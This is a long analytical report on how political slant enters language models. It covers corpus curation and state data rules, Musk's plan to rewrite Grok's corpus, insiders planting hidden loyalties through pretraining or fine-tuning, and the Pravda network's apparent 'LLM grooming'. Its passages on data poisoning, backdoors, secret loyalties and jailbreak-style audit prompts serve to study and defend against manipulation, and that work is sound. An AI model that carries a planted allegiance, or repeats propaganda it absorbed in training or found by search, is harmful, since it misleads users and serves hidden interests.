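The last part of the Kestrian test asks whether a hidden slant returns after a little more training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. When new data disturb the model, it does best overall by preserving its fit to the largest dataset and sacrificing the smaller ones. They compare this to springs connected in a row, where the same pull stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

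$$|D_i|\times\Delta_i\approx\text{constant}$$

Here |D_i| is the size of dataset i, and Δ_i is how much further the disturbance pushes the model's output from that dataset. If a pretraining corpus were 1,000 times as large as the post-training data, a little further training would damage what the model learned in post-training about 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity. They report finding it in several types of model, and say it is stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

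According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models that Ji and colleagues had aligned more thoroughly also deteriorated faster when later trained on bad examples. Those examples directly opposed the alignment training, so the experiment is a harsher test than further training on unrelated text, such as recipes, would be. The theory treats all the datasets as one pool and does not account for their order, which mattered in Tice and colleagues' experiments.

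Elasticity would also not necessarily restore a political slant. If a base model gives a mix of left-wing and right-wing answers, a post-trained model that reverts towards it will become less consistent rather than more partisan. To show that models return to the slant of their own corpora, researchers would need to compare two models pretrained on different corpora as both drift back.

Attempts to remove Chinese censorship from AI models raise the same difficulty. In early 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects censored in China. If a model used to refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and now describes it, the further training could have either overridden the restriction or masked it, since both would change its answers to direct questions.

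The original model also probably learned to refuse in post-training, since web pages seldom contain an assistant declining to answer. If so, Perplexity used one round of post-training to counteract another, and its success would reveal little about slant from the pretraining corpus. Training a model to stop refusing questions also need not change the slant of the answers it does give. In the audit by Waight and colleagues, for example, the later model DeepSeek V4 Pro praised China's political system even in English. To find out what slant remained in R1 1776, researchers could give it tasks in which China had an unstated interest, repeat them in Chinese, and test it again after some unrelated training.

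### Which slant comes from which stage?

Post-training seems to be the main reason models state strong, consistent opinions when asked. The voter study is the best evidence, because its base models gave stable answers but had no clear ideology. Qwen's preference for China probably also comes mainly from post-training, although a test based on a model's first choice between two letters can't rule out a weaker preference in the base model.

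Pretraining may still influence which opinions post-training strengthens. Ceron and colleagues' correlations fit this, and the belief-bias experiment shows that it is possible. But Olmo 3's post-training data leaned the same way as its pretraining corpus, so the direction of the model's slant could have come from either.

The difference between a model's answers in different languages is more likely to start in pretraining. Bladon and Bent emphasise that Chinese prompts had mixed effects on the finished models, making five more favourable to China and two less. But all seven base models became more favourable to China in Chinese, by an average of 0.32 log-odds, or 0.17 without the two whose readings Bladon and Bent trust least. The shift is small, and it may partly reflect translations that imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Still, it is what one would expect if Chinese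 text had tilted the models towards China before they were trained to be assistants.

If political slant behaves like social prejudice, slant that appears only in indirect tasks is the most likely to survive post-training. A developer can check a few hundred questions about Kestria and write better answers, but can't list every situation in which Kestria might benefit. None of these studies shows that post-training completely overrides political slant, because none shows that two models pretrained on opposed corpora agree on indirect tasks, in other languages and after further training.

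## Could a developer or a government plant an allegiance by choosing the corpus?

Kestria's press office has to get its articles past someone else's filters. A developer sets its own filters, and a government may be able to tell developers how to set theirs. Either could bias a corpus without writing anything false, because building a corpus mostly means deciding which text to keep and how often to show it to the model.

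### Four levers

A developer can include a source that a crawler would have missed, such as a state archive. It can also exclude text, repeat some documents more often than others, or have a language model rewrite them. These are all ordinary engineering methods, and Dolma 3's developers used every one, so a political use of them could be mistaken for routine work.

Suppose a corpus of a trillion tokens contains 10 billion about Kestria, and Kestria's government wrote 1 billion of those. If a source makes up a share s of the text on a subject and the developer shows it k times, its share becomes

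$$s' = \frac{ks}{1+(k-1)s}$$

The table applies this to the official text, then compares repetition with deletion.

| What the developer does | Official text on Kestria | Other text on Kestria | Official share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 billion tokens | 9 billion | 10% |
| Shows the official text seven times | 7 billion | 9 billion | 44% |
| Deletes nine tenths of the other text | 1 billion | 0.9 billion | 53% |
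| Both | 7 billion | 0.9 billion | 89% |

Repeating the official text seven times raises its share of the corpus only from 0.1% to 0.7%, but makes it nearly half of the training text about Kestria. Deletion has a slightly larger effect and removes only 0.8% of the corpus. These figures probably overstate the effect of repetition, since a model is likely to learn less from the seventh copy of an article than from the first.

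A developer can also choose when the model trains on something. If it saved Kestria's billion tokens for a 50-billion-token midtraining phase (also called annealing), they would make up 2% of that phase, twenty times their share of the whole corpus. Going by Tice and colleagues' results, each document would probably also have more influence that late in training.

### What a model never reads

The best evidence on exclusion comes from research on biological weapons. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train away its refusals, so in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion in an annealing phase.

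Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the annealing phase. A milder version used a classifier to restore harmless documents to the annealing data. The researchers tested the models on questions about related but publicly available biology. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. On general benchmarks, they did about as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

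That last result matters for Kestria because if removing more than 8% of a corpus has no visible effect on general benchmarks, removing the 0.8% in the table would be very unlikely to have one.

The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the relevant science over about 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that only masks dangerous knowledge by scrambling the model's internal processing of it. The same harmless training did not change the filtered models' scores, because they had little hidden knowledge to uncover.

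Still, 305 million tokens is a small amount. If the deleted documents were of average length, the strict filter removed more than 40 billion tokens from the main phase alone, although much of that was probably harmless text that happened to contain flagged words. The filtered models also did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so the missing facts were easy to supply in a prompt.

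### Would silence outlast praise?

O'Brien and colleagues did not study politics, so what follows is inference. Suppose one developer adds a great deal of praise for Kestria, while another removes every report about its political prisoners. The first model was still trained on those reports, so post-training that rewards balanced answers could lead it to mention the prisoners. The second model could learn the same balanced style but would have no information about the prisoners to include. The effect of removing criticism should therefore last longer than the effect of adding praise, at least when later developers don't know what is missing.

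A developer who does know has a much easier job. The biology experiment removed a broad technical field, which takes a lot of text to relearn, but a political scandal may consist of only a few facts. Wang and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim to teach a finished assistant false claims, and a true claim should be no harder to teach. A chatbot that searches the web might find reports of the scandal without any retraining.

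Criticism is also harder to remove than virology, because it turns up in novels, court records, jokes and football forums, often without the words a filter would look for. If the developer did remove it all, the model's ignorance of a famous event would be easy to notice.

Omitting facts from the corpus does not make a model loyal, either. A model that has never heard of Kestria's prisoners has no reason to prefer Kestrian suppliers. Omission can change a model's dispositions, since the base model that Tice and colleagues trained with most discussion of AI removed chose harmful actions less often. But choosing fewer harmful actions is very different from serving a particular government.

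*Deep Ignorance* includes one comparison between omission and addition. The researchers wrote false versions of the biology documents and mixed them into the annealing phase, expecting to make the filtered models more ignorant. They found no convincing benefit, and training on the false documents often raised the models' scores. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models guess, and that their documents were too disconnected to implant a coherent false picture. The result is therefore better evidence about bad synthetic documents than about praise in general.

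### China's rules on training data

A Chinese national standard sets rules for excluding material from training data. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. Under the standard, companies must sample every source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and they must not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must then filter everything they keep. When an assessor reads at least 4,000 random items, at least 96% should be acceptable.

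Many of the 29 kinds of content on the standard's list, such as invasions of privacy and breaches of copyright, would be unremarkable on a similar list in another country. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image", which could describe a good deal of accurate journalism. Because a source can be an entire website, a newspaper with such reporting in 6% of its articles would have the other 94% excluded as well.

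The standard does not require companies to add praise. Its tests include questions about China's political system and history that a model must not refuse, so a fully compliant model could not avoid politics and would have to answer from whatever text was left.

It's unclear how far companies comply. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the standards, doubts in *Translation Snapshot* (2025) that companies racing to release models will follow them closely. The rules are therefore much better evidence of what the government wants than of what is in any company's corpus. The four Chinese base models that Bladon and Bent tested did not favour China in English, but all four came out before the standard took effect.

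Officials and state institutes also choose material to include in training data. In December 2023 a committee of a Chinese cybersecurity association released a Chinese Basic AI Corpus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* describes the dataset as officially approved and in line with government policy, though it attributes the committee to the country's internet regulator. If a developer added these 50 billion tokens to a corpus the size of Llama 2's, which had 2 trillion, they would make up 2.4% of the total, or 9.1% if the developer included them four times.

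Some Chinese writers openly advocate choosing a corpus for political reasons. In *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* (2024), an article on building a Chinese AI corpus, Li Dong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences library argues that a model's political leaning depends mainly on its training corpus. He wants the state to make building such a corpus a national strategy and to keep its content in the correct political direction. The evidence on post-training suggests that he overstates the corpus's influence, at least on the opinions a model expresses when asked directly.

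Other official corpora have no obvious political aim. The Aocang corpus, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences and nearly 100 research institutions launched in July 2026, is a collection of scientific data, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). Draft rules for AI services that imitate human companions were more political. They required training datasets to conform to the state's core values and to traditional Chinese culture, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The final rules came into force on 15 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert).

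### Musk's plan for Grok

On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk complained on X that models trained on uncorrected data contain far too much garbage (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). He said xAI would use its next model, Grok 3.5 or perhaps "Grok 4", to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and would then retrain Grok on the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports that he also asked users to send in "divisive facts", by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true.

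Rewriting on this scale would be unusual, though developers already rephrase web pages for training. It would also concentrate power over the corpus. Independent authors make different mistakes, but if one model rewrote all their work, its leanings could appear in every document, and the rewriting could remove the disagreements that might have exposed those leanings.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that xAI carried out the plan. The company released Grok 4 the following month, which left little time to rewrite a pretraining corpus and train on it. The political shifts that the New York Times traced in Grok came from edits to its prompt. Musk's post is evidence only that the owner of a leading laboratory wanted to reshape a model's knowledge through its corpus.

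### Open curation and hidden loyalty

Neither case meets Kwon and colleagues' definition of a secret loyalty, because the Chinese government published its standard and Musk announced his plan publicly. The allegiance of some political models is openly stated. The Decoder's *China tests Xi Jinping LLM as a politically aligned language model* describes one such model, whose training material was limited in an attempt to avoid unwanted answers.

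But people can know a published rule without knowing how it affected a particular model. Suppose a bank in another country builds a customer service assistant on a Kestrian open-weight model. The bank may know that Kestria regulates training data, but not which newspapers the developer dropped or that the assistant has little information about Kestrian banking scandals. If the developer dropped stories about those scandals specifically to protect Kestrian banks and didn't disclose it, the result would be much closer to a secret loyalty than open curation is, even though both use the same tools.

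### Why would an insider choose pretraining?

An insider who wanted a loyal model could also tamper with post-training, which looks better in most respects. The insider can show the model exactly what to do, and Banerjee argues that there is less later training to undo the work. *CVC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a large corpus of value rules that Chinese researchers at state institutes built, intending it for alignment rather than pretraining.

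Experimenting with post-training is also far cheaper. The cost of training a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the token counts in *Deep Ignorance* give a rough idea of the difference.

| Where the insider intervenes | Tokens in one trial | Relative cost | Which models inherit the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pretraining corpus | 550 billion | about 1,800 | Everything built on the base model |
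| Late phase of pretraining | 50 billion | about 160 | Everything built on the base model |
| Fine-tuning | 305 million | 1 | That assistant and anything built on it |

An insider who changes the corpus doesn't need to fund the pretraining run, because the developer would pay for it anyway. The main difficulty is that the insider gets perhaps one attempt and can't easily test it first. Tests on small models would help only if the effect carried over to a large one, and the experiments on planted preferences and actions have given conflicting results about how model size matters.

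The last column of the table contains the main argument on the other side. A company may build many assistants and agents from one base model, and if it publishes the weights, thousands of outside developers may build more. Each of them would do their own post-training on a model with a bias they didn't know about. An insider who tampered with one assistant's fine-tuning data would affect only that assistant.

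A tilted corpus might also be harder to trace to a person than tilted post-training data. Post-training data often amount to a few million examples, and developers write or select them with particular behaviour in mind, so a reviewer who finds an example favouring Kestria has reason to ask who put it there. A pretraining corpus has hundreds of millions of documents or more, and a high quality score for Kestria's news agency could be innocently explained by its clean prose and free-to-crawl pages. But such decisions leave records in filter code and sampling weights. China's standard for pretraining data, described in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, requires companies to label every sample with its source. Anyone with access to those labels could count how often a favoured source appears.

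The better route depends on what the insider wants. Post-training is a much stronger candidate for instilling a loyalty that involves particular secret acts, since no experiment has produced one by choosing a corpus. Choosing the corpus has advantages for creating a broad tilt, or a gap in what a whole family of models knows, and the late phase of pretraining may offer the best compromise between influence and reach.

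A government with authority over developers can regulate both the corpus and the training that follows. The Chinese standard that requires companies to filter their corpora also requires them to fine-tune their models for safety, test the answers against the same list of prohibited content, and check the models regularly for backdoors.

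## What is the Pravda network, and is it aimed at AI models?

The Pravda network is a group of websites, aimed at dozens of countries, that post machine-translated copies of pro-Russian news. Since early 2025, many researchers have suspected it of publishing for AI models more than for people. Russia's government has no power over the corpora that OpenAI or Google build, but its supporters can publish on the open web.

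### How the network grew

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the operation in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites on shared infrastructure. The oldest group, 147 sites created from 2013, mostly carried harmless local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. Five more began publishing in the summer of 2023 under the name Pravda (Russian for "truth"), for readers in several Western countries, including France and Germany.

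The sites took their articles from Russian news agencies, official websites and channels on the messaging app Telegram. Software translated the articles, sometimes poorly. One French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column".

The network kept growing after it was exposed. Within weeks, EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reported that it had expanded significantly in Europe. By early 2025 it was using 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries, according to CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network*. In spring 2026, *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reported more than 150 websites and more than 80 languages. Totals differ between reports partly because old addresses redirect to new ones. The American Sunlight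 Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) found that 182 domains and subdomains led to only 97 distinct sites.

Investigators have traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* says that the company's owner has "dubious links" with the Russian-backed government there. The owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, started out in web development and search engine optimisation, according to a biography by Russian exiles summarised in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* records that the EU has imposed sanctions on both him and TigerWeb. These findings identify an operator, but not who pays for the work or what the customer asked for.

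### How much does it publish?

The best-known figure is 3.6 million articles in 2024, which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave in a report quoted by Seed Daily. The number seems to come from the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, which did not count the articles published in 2024. It picked ten of the 97 sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours in early 2025, and scaled up the average:

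$$213.4\ \text{articles}\times 97\ \text{sites}\times 182.5\ \text{two-day periods}\approx 3.8\ \text{million a year}$$

The project reported this as more than 3.6 million. One Serbian-language site published over half of the articles in the sample, and without it the estimate falls to about 2 million. But the project thought its estimate was too low, because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

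The total for 2024 was probably lower than 3.6 million articles. Briefly's *Hundreds of English-language websites link to pro-Kremlin propaganda*, which reproduces part of a Guardian story, gives about 6,000 articles a day for that year, or 2.2 million in total, and as many as 23,000 a day in May 2025. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, which introduced a public dashboard for tracking the sites, put the total for all years at 3.7 million, which is hard to reconcile with 3.6 million in 2024 alone. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, put the total at more than 5.8 million by November 2025.

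Some of the sites may since have slowed down. Centrum.cz reports that, according to the German broadcaster NDR, the German site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026. This is only one site, and in April 2026 DFRLab still described the network's volume as high. In February 2026, twenty of the network's sites carried a story about a call in which President Zelenskyy supposedly told Belgium's prime minister that the situation at the front was catastrophic. The story came from a local Belgian entertainment radio station, and no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call.

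Russian state outlets such as TASS and RIA Novosti are the most frequently cited individual sources, but the top five sources account for only about 12% of the articles on DFRLab's dashboard. Much of the rest comes from Telegram channels, which made up 80% of the sources NDR found on the German site. One of these channels has a name that means "lame duck". Censor.NET's *OpenAI has blocked Russian network that was using ChatGPT to spread disinformation* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI blocked accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts for Lahme Ente, a German Telegram channel whose name also means "lame duck". If the two are the same channel, which seems likely, some of the text on the German site was originally written by a language model.

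### The case that AI models are the audience

In a February 2025 report, the American Sunlight Project introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text in bulk so that AI models will absorb it in training or find it by search. The project inferred this motive mainly from how poorly the sites worked for human readers. They had no search function, scrolling often failed, and pictures overlapped the text. The site aimed at the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Of the 67 Telegram channels that the sites promoted, half had eight subscribers or fewer.

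The operators nevertheless kept adding sites, languages and copies. For instance, the pages for North Korea and Syria displayed identical articles in English. The project contrasted this with RT, Russia's state broadcaster, whose website has clear menus and a working search function. Russian propagandists evidently know how to build a site for human readers.

A public remark by John Mark Dougan is further evidence that the network may be aimed at AI models. Dougan is a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016 and runs about 300 websites with Russian ties, according to NewsGuard. At a conference in Moscow, he said that more diverse information would have more influence on the training of future AI, The Decoder reports. Dougan denies having ties to the Russian government (Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025) quotes one denial), and nobody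 has shown that he runs the Pravda network. His remark shows that the idea of influencing AI training was circulating among pro-Kremlin propagandists, but it doesn't establish what TigerWeb intended.

### Other reasons to flood the web

Much of this evidence would look the same if the operators only wanted to rank highly in search engines. When VIGINUM tested the French site in 2023, it ranked poorly for general searches such as "Russia War" but came top for narrow queries about current events, where it had less competition. A site that relies on such queries doesn't need a good home page, because visitors land directly on an article. Every extra article or subdomain gives it another chance to match an unusual search. The five early Pravda sites did have some visitors, averaging about 31,000 visits each in November 2023.

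The network also helps banned Russian outlets reach readers in Europe. The EU has restricted RT, RIA Novosti and several others, and DFRLab describes how the network republishes their articles at addresses that remain accessible. Influencing elections is another motive. The network expanded before the European Parliament elections of 2024, and DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) found that a subdomain for the United States appeared the day before that year's presidential election. A campaign aimed only at training data would have little reason to rush to publish before an election, since months can pass before a developer trains on a page.

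It is also possible that TigerWeb is mostly trying to impress whoever pays it. A contractor can report millions of articles and dozens of countries without showing that anyone changed their mind, and Western warnings about infected chatbots would make the report look better. This is speculation, because the terms on which TigerWeb works aren't public, but it would explain why the operators put so much effort into volume and so little into attracting readers.

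The American Sunlight Project also cites the timing. The first Pravda domain dates from February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. But by then the same operators had been running automated news sites for a decade, and they had expanded sharply in 2022 in response to the war. Mass duplication is also ambiguous evidence, because it helps a site appear in search results, but developers routinely remove duplicates from training data. The project acknowledged in a footnote that it didn't know whether developers would remove the network's duplicates.

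The project offered LLM grooming as one of three compatible motives, alongside saturating the web and making a claim more believable by repeating it in many places. Later accounts have been less cautious. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the network "almost certainly" intended to shape the answers of certain models. That is probably at least one of its aims by now, since the same pages can serve search engines, chatbots that search the web, and training crawlers without extra work. But the published case rests on the sites' design and an outsider's remarks, which aren't enough to distinguish an attempt to influence training from ordinary search optimisation.

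### Through Wikipedia, news sites and social media

The network's claims can spread further through other people's pages than through its own sites. In December 2023, an editor linked to two articles from the French Pravda site on a French Wikipedia page about a naval operation in the Red Sea, the day after the page was created. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) later found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

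That total overstates the problem. Almost 80% of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and the most common destination was a Crimean news site from the network's early years. Many supported biographies or accounts of local politics. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, they often appeared in articles about Russian military losses, a subject that does little to help the Kremlin. A model trained on Wikipedia learns from the editor's sentence, not the linked article, so a link matters only if the editor repeated something misleading.

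The same study found 153 references to the network in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts. Most of these notes cited the network to debunk a claim.

News and opinion sites look like a more serious route. ISD identified 919 websites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025, and examined one page from each of the 303 that published in English. It judged that 81% of these pages treated the network as a credible source and that only 3% explained what it was. Thirty-four sites with more than a million visits a month treated it as credible, with examples in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes.

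The linked claims weren't necessarily false, because the network also copies ordinary news. On 30 January 2025, for example, a fifth of a sample from its US site was about an air accident in Washington the day before. But when a respected outlet repeats a false claim, a quality filter will probably rate its page highly, and a developer who blocks the Pravda domains would still keep it. ISD points out that even a page that links to the network to refute it can help it, because search engines treat a link as a sign of relevance.

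### What Common Crawl contains

DFRLab found that the Common Crawl archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It attributes the increase partly to the site's settings, which allow crawlers in and give them a directory of its pages. It also suggests that the crawler's rating of the domain had risen. Links from other websites may have contributed to the higher rating.

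Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 articles would be 0.002% of a crawl even if they all appeared in the same one. DFRLab audited the raw archive, so its audit can't show how many articles passed any developer's filters. In the Dolma 3 pipeline, about one in eighty pages reached the final mix. At that rate, about 500 of the articles would remain. Olmo 3's training data can include very few of them, because its crawls ended in 2024.

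DFRLab says this material will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects important to Russian foreign policy, citing the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model. That confidence seems premature, because the finding came from a backdoor that made models output gibberish, and the network's articles have to compete with a huge amount of other reporting on the war in Ukraine.

DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had reached a real model by giving the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of known articles and checking whether it could continue them. The model's training data ended in December 2023, too early for most of the Pravda network's output, so DFRLab used other material. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It could not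 reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models reproduce repeated text much more readily than text that appears only once in their training data.

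DFRLab ran the same test on a Chinese operation, Glassbridge, in which public relations firms distribute state media under other names. Most of its pages load their content with scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive saved the pages without their text, which makes them poorly suited to reaching training data. The model did reproduce a Chinese state broadcaster's press release that DFRLab connects with the operation, but press releases also circulate through commercial newswires, and the model could have learned it from one of those.

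Ordinary filtering should remove much of the Pravda network's content. Deduplication would remove most copies of an article that appears in English on thirty subdomains. Length rules may exclude short reposts from Telegram, and a quality classifier may give low scores to clumsy translations. Blocking one domain, news-pravda.com, would remove most of the sites, since nearly all of them are now its subdomains.

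Translations are harder to deal with because deduplication won't match a TASS article in Russian with its Georgian version, so each counts as a new document. The Georgian site publishes more than 100 articles a day, many with grammatical errors, according to Myth Detector's *Pravda Network*. That would be a negligible addition to the English web, but developers have far less Georgian text to choose from. More than 36,000 articles a year could make up a noticeable share of the Georgian writing about Russia's wars if a developer's filters let bad grammar through.

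## When a chatbot repeats a Pravda claim, did it learn it or look it up?

Most popular chatbots can search the web while they answer, which is called retrieval. If one repeats a story from the Pravda network, it may have learned the story in training, or it may have just found it online and summarised it. Users usually can't tell which happened, and most audits of chatbots on Russian propaganda did not check.

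### What the audits found

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three kinds of prompt for each claim. It asked about the claim neutrally ("innocent"), asked for details as if the claim were true ("leading"), and tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation ("malign"), sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.6%) repeated the claim, 217 refuted it and 82 did neither. Fifty-six answers, including some that refuted the claim, linked to Pravda articles.

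In one of NewsGuard's later rounds, *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, counting both false answers and non-answers as failures. The March figure, counted the same way, was 52%, so either the chatbots had improved or the claims had become easier for them to counter.

Results from its audits on news in general also fluctuate widely. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the failure rate fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. A month later, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that false answers had risen from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, non-answers fell from 31% to zero, so the share of answers that refuted the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search,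 which led chatbots to attempt questions they used to decline.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower figures. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, but of the other 30 with Pravda links, ten presented the matter as one of conflicting reports and only one warned the user that Pravda was known for disinformation.

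All 34 links came from five questions. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its answers to each of three questions and in half of its answers to a fourth. Grok cited it in six of its eight answers to the fifth. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it. The 8% therefore averages a few questions where one chatbot usually found Pravda with many where none did.

In *Talking points*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) examined which sources chatbots cite but did not score whether their answers were true. The audit covered 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to questions about the war in Ukraine, asked in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited a source attributed to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for those demanding evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the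 Pravda network. Most of the other links to Russian state-attributed sources led to outlets such as RT or to sites tied to Russian intelligence agencies.

For a more recent audit, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots in July 2026. They asked a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, so the results are not specific to Pravda. On average, the chatbots refuted the stories about three quarters of the time. Compared with the first page of ordinary search results, the chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often, and the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

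### Why 33% and 5% differ

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the false claim or tried to elicit it. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for a ban that never happened. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* Zelensky had banned it, and told the chatbots to begin with a yes or no and finish with a list of sources. If 5% of the answers to NewsGuard's innocent prompts were false, about 48% of the answers to the other two kinds would have to be false for the average to reach 33.6%. That seems quite possible, but NewsGuard did not break the result down by prompt type.

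The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. In a 2024 audit of 570 prompts, NewsGuard had put answers with such caveats in a separate category. Counting them as misinformation raises the headline figure, but there is a case for doing so. NPR describes a Meta AI answer that presented a fabricated story as a French magazine's reporting and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it lacked official confirmation.

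The effect of the choice of claims is less obvious. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard. They added three about famous falsehoods that journalists had often debunked, which should have lowered their rate, and five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, which should have raised it. They also tested fewer chatbots, about seven weeks later, after NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to the network.

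Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure questions, and for conflating claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. The last complaint is only partly fair, since NewsGuard did count refutations separately. NewsGuard also sells data and auditing services to AI companies, so it has an interest in people taking the problem seriously. Alyukov and colleagues call their own study preliminary. Its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and different questions could easily have changed the result.

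Neither percentage estimates how often ordinary users encounter Russian disinformation, because both audits used questions that few people ask. The NewsGuard figure is better read as measuring how chatbots respond under pressure, and the lower figure as measuring how they respond to direct questions.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues explain their results with data voids, topics with so little reliable text that poor sources dominate search results. Their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda links. Many newspapers cover that subject, but few reputable outlets have written about whether the Pentagon supervises exactly 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, so a chatbot searching for those details may find little except the Pravda network's own article.

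This explanation fits a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, which found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. It may also explain why chatbots later answered two of NewsGuard's questions correctly. Fact-checkers had written about the claims by the time Alena Radina put the questions to ChatGPT and Copilot for a post published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), and both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Radina describes the test as anecdotal.

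Data voids and manipulation, which the study's title presents as alternatives, can occur together, because a propagandist can create a void and fill it. If a propagandist invents a purchase, for example, honest reporters have no reason to write about it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes how false stories about Zelensky's spending included distinctive names, such as that of a superyacht, so that anyone searching for the name together with his would find the story. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could target voids deliberately but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that copies everything will fill many voids without targeting them. The website Riddle sensibly concludes that the Harvard journal's findings and NewsGuard's do not contradict each other.

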